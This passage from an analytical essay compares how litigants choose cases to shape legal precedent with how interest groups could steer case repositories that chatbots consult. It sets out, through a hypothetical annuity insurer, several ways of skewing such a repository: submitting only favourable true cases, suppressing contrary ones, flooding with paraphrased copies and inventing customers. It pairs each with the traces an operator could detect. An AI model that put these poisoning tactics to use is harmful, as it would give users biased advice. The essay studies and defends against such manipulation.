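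The facts of *Magner v. Gallagher* were particularly awkward for those advocates. Landlords in St. Paul, Minnesota, were using a civil rights law to resist safety standards, arguing that the city's strict enforcement of its housing code would reduce the supply of homes for Black tenants. The city was asking the Court to reject their theory, but it withdrew its appeal in February 2012, shortly before the argument. Thomas Perez, who led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, had pressed the city to withdraw, and the department declined to join two unrelated whistleblower lawsuits against the city. Republican investigators in Congress later called the arrangement an improper bargain, which Perez denied.

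The second dispute came from Mount Holly, a New Jersey township that planned to demolish and redevelop a neighborhood where most residents were Black or Hispanic. The residents sued, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the township's appeal. The two sides settled in November 2013, a few weeks before oral argument.

The Court did rule in a third case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), accepting disparate impact claims by 5 votes to 4 but setting limits on them. The plaintiff was a nonprofit that promotes racial integration, so the facts were more favorable to the theory than those of a dispute over landlords' code violations.

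The advocates delayed a national rule by withholding the first two cases and waiting for a better one, but nobody can know whether they changed the rule. The same nine justices sat on the Court from 2012 to 2015, and they might have ruled the same way in *Magner*. This uncertainty applies to nearly every case that somebody settles to avoid a precedent.

### Does organization win cases?

People remember famous campaigns partly because they succeeded, so statistics give a broader picture. Political scientists have found fairly consistently that governments win most often, followed by businesses and then individuals. In federal appeals courts between 1925 and 1988, the federal government won 51.3 percent of the appeals it brought, state and local governments 45.5 percent, businesses 30.8 percent, and individuals 26.1 percent.

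In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert (1999) reports these figures but doubts that repeat play explains them. Repeat players usually have more money and power than their opponents, and no study had separated these advantages from the effect of experience in court. Criminal defendants are a useful test because some appear in court repeatedly. Experience does not help them, and a criminal record generally makes things worse for them. The gap between businesses and individuals is also small, and some businesses may rarely go to court.

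The government's success has other possible causes. Judges may trust government lawyers, or share their view of the public interest. Government lawyers also have more cases than they can appeal, and their reputations may suffer if they lose, so they have reasons to drop weak appeals even if they never think about precedent.

Figures in Galanter's essay suggest that choosing the right appeals was not the federal government's main advantage in the Supreme Court. The Solicitor General, who represents the government there, approved appeals in only about a tenth of the cases where the government had lost and could appeal, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Yet the government won about 70 percent of its appeals, only slightly more than the two-thirds or so that appellants won in general. Its advantage was larger when the other side had chosen to appeal. It won 56 percent of those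 cases in the mid-1960s, far more than other parties in that position.

The study of federal appeals courts supports the opposite conclusion. It found that being a repeat player was more closely linked to success for the appealing party than for the responding party. The study argued that wealth should help both sides equally, while only the appealing side can choose its cases. Lempert accepts that this fits Galanter's theory but thinks the government's special position could produce the same result.

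Win rates also omit settled cases, which matter most to the theory. If repeat players settle the cases they expect to lose, perhaps by paying the other side large sums, the published decisions will exaggerate their success. Lempert notes that weaker parties may win less often but win the more important precedents. He suspects that wealthy interests have gained more from lobbying legislators than from choosing which cases to litigate.

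The sociologist Catherine Albiston identified a way that precedent could become skewed even when employers lose most disputes. She studied lawsuits under a 1993 law on family and medical leave. Employers can ask a judge to decide a case before trial, and their control over appeals from those decisions can help produce precedents that favor them. Lempert asks whether employers make this request strategically or in every case. The precedents might lean the same way regardless, but under the definition of capture used for repositories, a side effect of routine practice would count as accidental bias rather than capture.

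Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, is more confident that organization helps. He considers individuals' poor record against organizations one of the most stable findings in the field. He also stresses the hopeful side of Galanter's theory, that weaker parties can gain by organizing. Campaigns for equal pay used litigation to influence policy, and legal aid lawyers helped establish a right to housing for homeless families in some states. However, Epp concedes that researchers usually have to treat "organization" as a stand-in for "repeat player" and seldom know what each side hoped to gain. A party that wanted delay or publicity may count a loss as a success.

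Epstein and Rowland (1986), in *Interest Groups in Court*, concluded from early research that interest groups' involvement in litigation did make a difference. The two political scientists changed their assessment in *Debunking the Myth of Interest Group Invincibility in the Courts* (1991), which found that groups were no more likely to win than other litigants in federal district courts, where trials take place.

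This is good evidence against the idea that groups rarely lose, but weaker evidence about their power to change rules. A group that wants to overturn a precedent has to bring cases it should lose under existing law, as the teachers in *Friedrichs* did. District courts must follow the precedents of higher courts, so their rulings are a poor measure of a long campaign's effect.

Groups that do not sponsor a case can still affect it by filing amicus briefs. *Friends of the Court* reports that these briefs made the side they supported more likely to win in the Supreme Court, probably because of the information they supplied. This is less worrying than if the briefs had worked by showing the justices how many groups were on one side, but information can still mislead when only one side can afford to collect it.

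Experienced lawyers may matter as much as experienced clients. The 2014 Reuters investigation *The Echo Chamber* identified 66 lawyers who made up less than 1 percent of those filing appeals at the Supreme Court but were involved in 43 percent of the cases the Court agreed to decide from 2004 through 2012. Most worked for firms with mainly corporate clients. The figures don't show that these lawyers caused the Court to take the cases, since clients with strong cases may seek them out. Lempert had earlier criticized Galanter for neglecting such lawyers, because a one-shotter who hires a specialist gains many of a repeat player's advantages.

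Together, the studies support the claim that well-resourced parties do better in court, but they provide much weaker evidence that choosing cases is the reason. The car manufacturers and the major campaigns show that parties choose cases for the legal rules they might establish. Formal models can estimate how much this might matter, but the statistics cannot isolate its effect.

### How far courts resemble AI repositories

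Caputo's essay also compares judges with AI systems, arguing that both apply patterns from past decisions to situations nobody foresaw. He defends the use of cases by arguing that a word like "fairness" means little until people have applied it. Decided examples make the principle specific and should make the system's answers easier to predict. They also let people who disagree about principles agree on a particular result. Caputo, who has collaborated with the University of Washington team since writing the essay, favors combining cases with principles because cases alone don't show which similarities matter.

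These reasons to think that cases guide an AI system well apply equally to cases that an interest group has chosen. Seven selected insurance rulings would also make the next decision more predictable. Caputo suggests that an AI model could check whether a judge's ruling is consistent with past cases, since the model would have no political aim. But even a neutral model would treat the selected rulings as the pattern to follow.

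How well the legal evidence carries over depends on several practical differences.

Setting a legal precedent takes time and money. The NAACP needed 18 years to get from *Murray* to *Brown*, and each step required a real person with a suitable grievance. When Lloyd Gaines disappeared, his case could not continue. In a repository that accepts public submissions, a person can write a case in a few minutes, and a language model can write hundreds. This removes some of the advantage of wealth, but it also removes the expense that keeps most people from flooding a court with cases.

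Withholding cases also works differently. A car manufacturer had to pay each dealer whose case might set a bad precedent, whereas a company that contributes to a repository can leave out its awkward cases without paying anyone. However, it usually can't stop others from submitting them, and the Washington procedure allows even invented cases. Withholding is therefore unreliable unless only the company knows that such situations occur.

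In court, the opposing party has a reason to point out missing facts and unfavorable precedents. This protection is imperfect, since a party who rarely litigates may settle before the judge hears any of this. But courts generally require a real dispute between opponents, and most repositories don't. In the Washington project, experts and crowd workers judged the cases they received, but nobody had the job of arguing that a case was unrepresentative or that an opposing case was missing.

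A company's private library of cases may resemble an internal complaints system more than a court. Epp discusses research on such systems in large organizations, where the mediators come almost entirely from management and have strong reasons to favor it. A platform that writes the policy, selects the cases and employs the moderators has a similar conflict of interest. Lempert cautions that an internal system can still leave people better off if they previously had no realistic way to complain.

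Judges usually explain their important decisions, and Caputo values the detailed facts in their opinions because later courts can use them to decide how far a precedent extends. In *Harris*, the Court relied on such facts when it declined to extend *Abood* to home-care workers. If a repository stores only a verdict, later readers can't tell which facts produced it, and an unusual case may influence situations its judges never considered. Caputo recommends that members of the public explain their verdicts and that developers feed those explanations back into the system. PolicyCraft already asks its users for reasons.

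A court's reasons can also help a group plan its next case. After *Knox*, opponents of union fees knew that several justices doubted the basis for them. A repository that published an explanation of why a case narrowly failed would give an interest group similar guidance about what to submit next.

A party that loses in court can often appeal to different judges. Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot may not know that a stored case influenced it, or which one. Some repositories allow corrections, such as the repairs crowd workers could make in the Washington project, but these don't give the people affected by the verdicts a right to have them reviewed.

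Adding a right of appeal would not fully solve this. Only a losing party can appeal, and the government's record shows that an experienced litigant can choose carefully which losses to appeal. If a repository reviewed verdicts only when someone complained, organized groups would probably file most of the complaints, and verdicts that hurt scattered individuals would stay in place.

Courts can overrule their own precedents, but this can take decades. *Abood* lasted 41 years, and *Plessy* was 58 years old when *Brown* rejected it for public schools. In many areas, Congress can respond sooner by changing the law. Caputo argues that case-based AI needs comparable public oversight of how systems extend past verdicts to new situations.

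A repository's operator can delete or relabel a case in a day. That makes mistakes easier to correct, at least in systems that look up their cases, but it also makes the repository easier for an interest group to influence. Opponents of union fees had to wait for a fifth vote on the Supreme Court, whereas a group targeting a private repository might need to persuade only one policy team. The Court also overrules precedents in public, but a company can change its repository without telling anyone.

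After a group wins a precedent, someone often still has to enforce it. Galanter cites a study of Detroit's landlord and tenant court after tenants gained new legal defenses. Tenants raised them in only 3 percent of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97 percent. Landlords had no reason to tell tenants about the new defenses, and most tenants probably had no lawyer to do so.

A system that looks up similar cases can find a favorable verdict even if the user doesn't know it exists. If the Detroit defenses had been cases in a chatbot's repository, the chatbot could have mentioned them to every tenant who described a relevant problem. A verdict planted by a landlords' association would reach those tenants just as easily. An interest group could therefore gain more from a repository than past legal campaigns may suggest, since it would not have to pay for enforcement after it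 had won.

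## A formal model of choosing which cases make the law

Records of past lawsuits can't show how much the choice of cases matters, because nobody knows what courts would have ruled if other disputes had reached them. A mathematical model makes it possible to calculate the law with and without a litigator who chooses the cases, although the result depends on the model's assumptions. Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, builds such a model and finds that a litigator with a little power to choose cases improves the law on average, even if her aims are extreme, but that with more power she can make it worse than it would be if cases reached the courts by chance.

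### Why a good court makes a bad rule

The title comes from an old legal saying. When a sound rule would be cruel to the person in court, judges may bend it to help them, and the bent rule then applies to everyone else. One of Shahshahani's examples is Cindy Lee Garcia, an actor who took a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. The filmmakers dubbed her lines with insults to the prophet Muhammad, and she received death threats after the trailer appeared on YouTube. She claimed copyright in her performance to get the trailer removed. Copyright in a film normally belongs to whoever has artistic control, but a panel of a federal appeals court ruled for her in 2014. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision a year later.

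In the model, a case consists of two facts, each a number from 0 to 1. The claimant ought to win if the second fact is larger than the first. But a legal rule can depend only on the first fact, just as the threats against Garcia were irrelevant under copyright law. A rule is therefore a cutoff. Claimants win if their first fact is below the cutoff and lose if it is above. When all combinations of facts are equally common, the best cutoff is 0.5, and even that gives the wrong result in a quarter of cases.

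The court is well-meaning and knows the best cutoff, but it also cares about the people in front of it:

court's payoff = −|r − H| + e × (1 if the result is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Here r is the cutoff the court chooses and H is the best cutoff, so the court loses more as the distance between them grows. The number e measures how much the court cares about getting this particular case right.

Suppose the first fact is 0.6 and the second is 0.9. The claimant ought to win, but she loses under the best cutoff, 0.5. The court can let her win by raising the cutoff to 0.6, which makes the rule worse by 0.1. It does so if it values the right result at more than 0.1. If her first fact had been 0.9 and her second 0.95, letting her win would have made the rule worse by 0.4, and the court would have been less willing to do it. Cases close to the best cutoff are therefore more likely to distort the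 law, but by less.

Shahshahani assumes e is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. When cases arrive at random, one in six moves the cutoff away from 0.5. Averaged over all cases, the law ends up 1/48 (about 0.021) from the best cutoff.

### One chance to pass over a case

Shahshahani then adds a litigator who cares only about the rule:

litigator's payoff = −|r − L|

L is the lawyer's preferred cutoff. The formula has no term for the case's result, so she gains from her client's victory only if it moves the rule. She looks at one random case and either brings it or passes. If she passes, the next random case makes the law, and she can't reject that one. She therefore brings the first case unless she expects a random one to produce a better rule for her.

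A litigator who wants the cutoff at 1, as far from 0.5 as possible, passes over any case that would lead the court to lower it, which is about one case in twelve. She brings the cases that would raise it. She is also willing to bring the many cases that would leave it at 0.5, because a random replacement would be no better for her on average. Her choices remove most of the downward distortion but leave the upward distortion. Under Shahshahani's formulas, the average distance from the best cutoff falls from 0.021 to about 0.012. It would fall to about 0.003 if she wanted the best cutoff herself.

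The extreme litigator helps because she is less shortsighted than the court. She has no sympathy for a particular claimant that might lead her to accept a bad rule, and she blocks the cases in which the court's sympathy would move the law away from her preferred rule. Some of those cases would have moved the law far from 0.5.

Shahshahani offers one real example, *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* (1970), in which a federal appeals court held that tenants' duty to pay rent depends on the landlord keeping the home fit to live in. Lawyers from a publicly funded legal services office chose sympathetic tenants and brought bags of dead mice and roaches from their apartments to the courtroom. Other people's lawsuits also shaped the law, so these lawyers never controlled which cases the courts saw. Shahshahani thinks they improved the law by bringing in some sensible principles from contract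 law, but he concedes that uncontroversial examples are hard to find because people tend to approve of the campaigns they agree with. The result rests on the mathematics, and *Javins* mainly shows what modest influence might look like.

### What happens when she can wait

A litigator's selection power is the number of candidate cases she can pass over before one is decided. To study greater selection power, Shahshahani simplifies the model. Each case is now a single number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the court always sets the cutoff at that number, so a case at 0.3 produces a cutoff of 0.3. The best cutoff is still 0.5, so almost every case makes bad law, and what matters is how bad that law is.

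Without a litigator, the law ends up 0.25 from the best cutoff on average. Now suppose a litigator wants a cutoff of 0.8 and can reject one case, after which she must take the next. A random case would be 0.34 from her ideal on average, so she accepts any case closer than that, meaning any above 0.46. The cases she rejects lie between 0 and 0.46 and are 0.27 from the best cutoff on average, while the random cases that replace them average 0.25. She rejects the first case 46 percent of the time, and each rejection brings the law 0.02 closer to the best cutoff on average, so the overall average distance falls from 0.25 to about 0.241.

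With a second pass, she can turn down the first case she sees and still expect to finish about 0.234 from her ideal, because she has one pass left. She therefore rejects everything below 0.566, including cases very close to 0.5 that would have made excellent law. The rejected cases are now only 0.225 from the best cutoff on average, and their replacements average 0.241. The overall distance rises to about 0.259, which is worse than having no litigator.

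The table gives the average distance from the best cutoff for three litigators, calculated from Shahshahani's formulas.

| Passes | Litigator wants 0.7 | Litigator wants 0.75 | Litigator wants 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No litigator | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| One | 0.229 | 0.236 | 0.241 |
| Two | 0.217 | 0.242 | 0.259 |
| Three | 0.212 | 0.245 | 0.274 |
| Unlimited (limit) | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.300 |

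In the last row, the litigator can wait as long as she likes, so she holds out for a case almost exactly at her own ideal. The law then ends up as far from 0.5 as she is.

This also explains the pattern Shahshahani finds across all litigators. If a litigator's ideal cutoff is within about 0.235 of the best cutoff, every additional pass improves the law. If it is between about 0.235 and 0.25 away, extra passes eventually make the law worse, but never worse than random cases would. If it is more than 0.25 away, enough passes make the law worse than random cases would. In this version, one pass never does harm, though it makes no difference if the litigator's ideal is exactly 0 or 1.

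### Does bad law correct itself?

Shahshahani assumes that the law is sticky, meaning that later judges can't change a rule once a case has set it. Economists had earlier suggested instead that repeated litigation gradually removes bad rules, even if nobody sets out to improve the law. They called a rule efficient if no alternative would leave the people it affects better off in total.

The economist Paul Rubin proposed one such theory in 1977. His survey of the field, *Judge Made Law* (1998), explains that the theory starts from the fact that people settle most disputes, so only the few that reach a judgment can change the law. Suppose a rule costs factories $10 million a year and saves their neighbors $6 million. If both sides expect many more disputes, the factories would gain more from overturning the rule than the neighbors would from keeping it. Settling one dispute leaves the rule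 in place for the next, so the factories keep going to court. Judges therefore get more chances to overturn inefficient rules than efficient ones, so efficient rules last longer. George Priest reached a similar conclusion, also in 1977, by arguing that people are more likely to litigate under inefficient rules because those rules raise the stakes of disputes.

William Landes and Richard Posner soon pointed out that a failed challenge can strengthen a bad precedent. Jack Hirshleifer's criticism, which Rubin considers perhaps the most useful, was that the law may come to favor whichever side can organize most easily. If the example is reversed, the rule saves one factory owner $6 million and costs 10,000 households $1,000 each. The households lose more in total, but the rule survives because the loss is spread so widely that no single household would pay for a lawsuit over its $1,000.

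Rubin accepted this and argued that judge-made law had looked efficient because most of it dated from a time when organizing an interest group was expensive. In his survey, he concludes that the theories failed to explain why the common law should be efficient, though they shifted attention from judges to litigants.

Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer took a middle position in 2007. As Shahshahani describes their model, later judges can't change the part of a rule that an earlier case settled, but they can add a second relevant fact. The whole rule is then fixed. For example, if an earlier case made the rule on dog bites depend only on breed, a later court could make it also depend on whether someone had provoked the dog. Models of this general kind give moderately optimistic results about the law's development.

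These theories don't directly contradict Shahshahani, because he asks how good a rule is when a case first sets it, while Rubin and Priest ask how long it lasts. Rubin and Priest's theories would apply to a repository only if people who get bad answers kept challenging the verdicts behind them, and users who can't see those verdicts are unlikely to do that.

### Small steps or one large request

A litigator also has to decide how much to ask for. Baker and Biglaiser (2014), in *A Model of Cause Lawyering*, study a lawyer who wants courts to extend legal protection to a minority group. The protection can be absent, moderate or robust, which she values at 0, 60 and 100 respectively. A court grants a request to move one step half the time, but a request to move two steps only one time in eight. If a court refuses a request, she can never obtain that level of protection.

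If she asks for robust protection immediately, she gets it with probability 1/8. If she fails, she can still ask for moderate protection, and her overall probability of ending up with it is 7/16. The expected value of this approach is 38.75. If she moves one step at a time, she ends up with robust protection a quarter of the time, moderate protection a quarter of the time and nothing half the time. The expected value is then 40, so small steps are slightly better.

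Now suppose she cares less, and values moderate protection at 40 and robust protection at 50. The large request is then worth 23.75 to her, and small steps only 22.5. Baker and Biglaiser conclude that, among patient advocates, the most passionate should be the most cautious, because small steps give them the best chance of eventually winning robust protection. A less passionate advocate would rather protect her chance of a moderate gain. This conclusion depends on their assumption that courts are more willing to allow two small changes in turn than one large change. They think their conclusion fits the civil rights lawyers who challenged segregated law schools before segregated schools for children.

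Caution is the better strategy in this model partly because a refusal is permanent. If a repository deletes the submissions it rejects, a group can try again. With the original values, the lawyer could ask for robust protection, fail without penalty and then start on the small steps, which would raise her expected value from 40 to 47.5. If she could repeat the large request indefinitely, she would eventually win it. An operator who keeps rejected cases on file with their verdicts, and checks new submissions against them, restores some of the penalty for failure.

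Small steps would still be hard to detect. If each new case differed only slightly from one the judges had already approved, people might not notice how far the verdicts had moved over fifty submissions. Baker and Biglaiser predict that opponents of a passionate advocate will warn courts about a slippery slope, but most repositories have no such opponents.

### Testing the model against a repository

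The most reassuring result is that one pass improves the law, but it depends on a single case setting the rule. Errors in either direction are then equally bad, and a litigator who blocks the worst errors on one side helps. But she also shifts the law toward her own preference. With one pass, the litigator who wants a cutoff of 0.8 raises the average cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.62, even as she reduces the cutoff's average distance from 0.5.

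In a larger collection, random errors can cancel out while the tilt remains. If an operator set a cutoff by averaging 100 random cases from the simplified model, the cutoff would typically land about 0.02 from the best one. If the same litigator had one pass for each of the 100 cases and still rejected those below 0.46, the average would land near 0.62, roughly five times as far away. Selection therefore does clear harm here, although it helped when one case decided everything.

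These figures don't apply directly to real repositories, which don't average cutoffs. If a system looks up similar cases and takes a vote, its answer depends on which cases are near the request. Like averaging, though, voting can cancel scattered errors but not a consistent bias. Shahshahani's result is therefore not a good reason to let interest groups choose a repository's cases.

Selection power is also likely to be greater, because writing a case costs much less than litigating one. A contributor could try many drafts on a public chatbot and submit only the few that suit them, which is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the row for one pass. But the litigator in the model can keep a case from making law, at least for one round, by passing over it, whereas in an open repository someone else may submit it anyway.

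Rivals could make a large difference, but Shahshahani leaves competition between litigators to future work. Extending his example suggests that the effect depends on whether one litigator can bring a case without the other's agreement. Suppose one litigator wants 0.2, another wants 0.8, and each would accept any case within 0.34 of her ideal. If either can bring a case alone, every case suits at least one of them, so the first case always makes the law. The average distance returns to 0.25 and the tilt disappears. If both have to agree, they accept only cases between 0.46 and 0.54 and otherwise leave the choice to chance. The average distance falls to about 0.232, again with no tilt. Both calculations assume that the two sides are equally organized, which Hirshleifer's criticism gives reason to doubt.

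Verdicts in a repository are easier to revise than the law in Shahshahani's model, so a bad verdict need not last. Whether this helps depends on who asks for revisions. If an operator reopens a verdict whenever someone submits a new case on the same point, a group that loses can use each revision as another chance to win.

The model also measures the law against the court's own ideal. If a repository's judges want a cutoff of 0.6 but the repository is supposed to serve a standard of 0.5, the model would count a rule at 0.6 as perfect even though it is wrong. A litigator pulling toward 0.3 might improve the verdicts, and one pulling toward 0.8 might make them worse while appearing only slightly biased to the judges. Someone has to set the standard independently of the judges before the model can be used to determine whether a group's influence is harmful.

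Judges may not see the facts accurately either. In an extension of the model, Shahshahani studies appeals courts that must accept a trial court's account of the facts unless it is clearly wrong. The trial court can shade the facts to get the result it wants, and the appeals court may respond by distorting the rule. Both courts can end up with a rule they like less than an available alternative. Very easy cases avoid this problem because no plausible shading of the facts would change the outcome. A contributor who describes a case for a repository has similar freedom, so checking matters most for cases where a small change in the description would change the verdict.

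In Shahshahani's account, judges distort the law when they can't help one person without changing the rule for everybody. Some legal doctrines let them help the person and leave the rule unchanged. For example, a court can dismiss a claim because the claimant waited unreasonably long, without altering the law the claim was about. Shahshahani argues that such exceptions protect the law as well as the person. An operator could likewise let staff correct a chatbot's answer in an unusual situation without adding the case to the repository. People judging an invented case may feel less pressure to distort a rule, since they have no real person to help. Vivid details could still sway them, as the lawyers in *Javins* presumably hoped the dead mice would sway the court.

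The mix of cases can be skewed even when nobody chooses them strategically. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that the case in front of a court may systematically distort its view of the general rule. Shahshahani's clearest example is American law on police searches. Courts mostly make this law when a defendant asks them to exclude evidence of a crime, and judges are reluctant to let a criminal go free. Supreme Court decisions about suspects who had confided in undercover informants later helped to remove constitutional protection from everyone's bank records.

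Rules about who may sue can make this worse. In 2013 the Supreme Court refused to let a group of lawyers, human rights advocates and media organizations challenge a surveillance law, because it considered their fear of being watched too speculative. Courts will still make surveillance law, but in cases about accused criminals and terrorists. Shahshahani (2025) warns more generally, in *When Hard Cases Make Bad Law*, that strict limits on who can sue may leave courts to make law from hard cases. A repository that drew its privacy cases mainly from requests its operator had flagged as suspicious would have the same problem, and its verdicts would probably be too strict for other requests.

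## Steering a repository through the cases submitted

Suppose an insurance company sells an annuity, a contract in which a customer pays a lump sum and receives a guaranteed income later. Customers who withdraw their money within seven years pay a heavy charge. A 62-year-old with $80,000 in savings asks a chatbot whether she should buy one. The chatbot looks up the nine most similar cases in its repository, and the verdict in all nine is to explain the charge, compare the annuity with other products and recommend nothing. The company would rather the chatbot recommended the annuity. If the chatbot follows the majority of the nine, the company needs to add five cases that are more similar to hers and have the verdict "recommend".

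It could try to get them in several ways, some of which involve no lying. The example is hypothetical, and the nearest real evidence comes from campaigns aimed at regulators who invite public comments, chatbots that search the web, and a leaderboard that ranks AI models. Most of these episodes show that an organization had a motive and made an attempt, but few show that the outcome changed.

### True cases, carefully chosen

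The company has records of everyone who has bought the annuity. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 customers needed their money early and paid the charge. The company writes up cases about the other 700, who left their money alone and were content with the result. It needs only its own files and a writer. As with the games company described earlier, each case is true and its verdict may be reasonable, but together the cases leave out everyone who needed their money early.

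The 62-year-old hasn't mentioned when she will need her savings, so the chatbot has no obvious reason to reject the company's cases as irrelevant. A fairer selection would have included some customers who paid the charge, and the chatbot might then have asked her when she will need the money.

Fact-checking would not expose this tactic, because the only trace is a pattern across the company's submissions. If the company had picked 40 customers at random, the chance that none had paid the charge would be less than one in a million. An operator who knew how many customers usually pay it, and which submissions came from the company, could be almost certain that somebody had selected the cases. But the chance that five random customers had all avoided the charge is about one in six, so the five cases that the company needs for this request would look ordinary.

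### Cases the company keeps to itself

The company also says nothing about the 300 customers who paid. Its silence keeps contrary cases from being added alongside the favorable ones, though it doesn't by itself change the chatbot's answer, because the nine existing cases remain in place. This works only while nobody else describes the same experience, so the company might offer its angriest customers refunds if they agree not to discuss the matter. The repository contains no record of any of this, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere, for instance at complaints to a financial regulator.

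A dispute about AI leaderboards also involves choosing which results to publish and withholding the rest. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few developers had been able to test several private variants of a model there and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

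Publishing only the best result exaggerates a model's quality even if nobody cheats. Suppose ten variants of a model are equally good, and chance typically moves each measured score about 10 points up or down. The highest score will then average about 15 points above the true level. A contributor who showed ten drafts of a case to ten panels of raters and submitted only the highest-rated one would benefit in the same way.

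LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It replied that it tried to honor every developer's request for tests, that it published scores only for released models, and that the paper's simulations were flawed. The chosen variant may also be the one users like best, in which case choosing it is ordinary product development. The private testing shows an attempt to find a high-scoring model, but how much it distorted the rankings is still disputed. Released models also keep collecting votes, so a lucky score tends to fall toward the true one, whereas a lucky verdict in a repository stays unless the operator asks new raters to judge the case again.

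### Sympathetic customers

The company might choose a satisfied customer whose case is likely to win sympathy, such as a widow who lost a third of her savings in a stock market crash and wants to be sure of paying her rent, and submit her case. Choosing cases this way requires a large pool of customers and some idea of what sways raters. It hardly changes the number of cases in the repository, but it may change the verdicts. Raters who would normally only compare products may feel that this woman deserves a clear recommendation. The chatbot may then make the same recommendation to people in different circumstances, such as a married man with a good pension.

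The tactic leaves traces in details that have little bearing on the question. The widow's rent has some bearing on whether a guaranteed income suits her, but her husband's death mostly doesn't. If an operator removed the mention of his death and new raters reached a different verdict, sympathy would be the likely reason. The tactic is also limited because details that make a case moving can make it less similar to an ordinary request, so the chatbot may not retrieve it.

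In the University of Washington procedure, a group might not have to submit the widow's story. Feng and colleagues let crowd workers repair generated cases, so a worker who favored the company could have added the widow to a case already in the collection.

The evidence that advocates try this tactic comes mainly from courts. In *Javins*, for example, the tenants' lawyers chose their clients with care. In the comment campaigns described below, the effect of appealing facts can't be separated from the effect of the number of messages.

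### The same case many times

Once raters have approved one favorable case, the company can submit it again in different words. It needs a language model to rewrite the case and enough accounts to make the copies look independent. If eight copies receive the same verdict as the original, all nine can fill the whole retrieval window, and the vote is then 9 to 0 on the basis of one customer's experience.

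Flooding is probably the easiest of these tactics to notice. The submissions may arrive close together, come from new accounts, or share wording. Software can vary the wording, but the chatbot will only retrieve copies that are close in meaning to the same request, so the copies must also be close in meaning to one another. An operator can therefore find them with the similarity measure the chatbot uses to retrieve cases, although genuine customers who ask a common question would form a similar cluster.

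### Invented customers

If the company has no suitable customers, it can make some up. It can also invent people who lost money in a rival's product. This takes only a writer or a language model, plus false names if the operator asks who is submitting. The repository then contains events that never happened, and a rare situation may look common. Nobody will be able to produce a contract or bank record for these customers, and if the company used a real person's name, that person may deny having written anything.

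Language models may not yet write very convincing submissions. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million public comments on American federal regulation and asked models to give their own feedback on proposed rules. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The models wrote in more general terms than people did, with fewer citations and less personal experience, and assigning them a persona didn't fix this. However, the study did not test anyone who was trying to deceive a reader, and a case in a repository needs much less detail than a comment on a federal rule.

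### What happened when campaigns flooded regulators

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before making the rule final. Campaigns to influence this process often combine near-duplicate comments with fabricated ones.

The largest known example dates from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. One 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million, according to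 Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

The industry's campaign relied on lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details for advertisers. Firms reused names and addresses instead of finding real supporters. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Her office obtained $4.4 million in penalties and repaid profits. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* names the marketing firms as Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media. An insurer that paid a contractor for every customer story could likewise end up with invented cases it never asked for.

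The investigation established a motive and an attempt on an enormous scale, but it did not establish that the attempt had any effect. The FCC repealed the rules, but it had proposed to do so before the comments arrived. Its final decision cited individual comments by number, which is unusual. Spangher and colleagues describe earlier research that traced about 1,200 links between the agency's responses and the comments, of which there were 22 million.

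*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that the public alarm rested on a basic misunderstanding of the comment process. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both have had to read and answer comments in federal jobs, and they think a large total can hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule.

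This is less reassuring for a repository, because an official can treat a thousand copies of a letter as one argument, while a chatbot that follows the majority counts each copy it retrieves as a separate vote.

The number of comments may also matter more to politicians than to expert staff. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject a plan to put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but it had received more than 20,000 emails against this plan. Public records showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

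Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. In *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, Wilkins quotes Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, as saying in a sponsored interview that CiviClick made "the ultimate difference". But Klink sells such campaigns, so he has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The vote has other explanations. Klink himself said the wider effort had brought in almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups. An earlier version of the newspaper's report, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, adds that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalized gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many opponents were worried about costs. The campaign tried to change the result, and with a margin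 of two votes it may have succeeded, but nobody has shown that it did.

It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake. According to Planning Magazine, the agency contacted roughly 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages. Those replies are enough to suspect that the campaign used some people's names without permission, but too few to estimate how often among 20,000 emails. The agency reached no firm conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive denied that AI had written the letters and suggested that the three people might have forgotten. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, nevertheless treats all the emails as fake.

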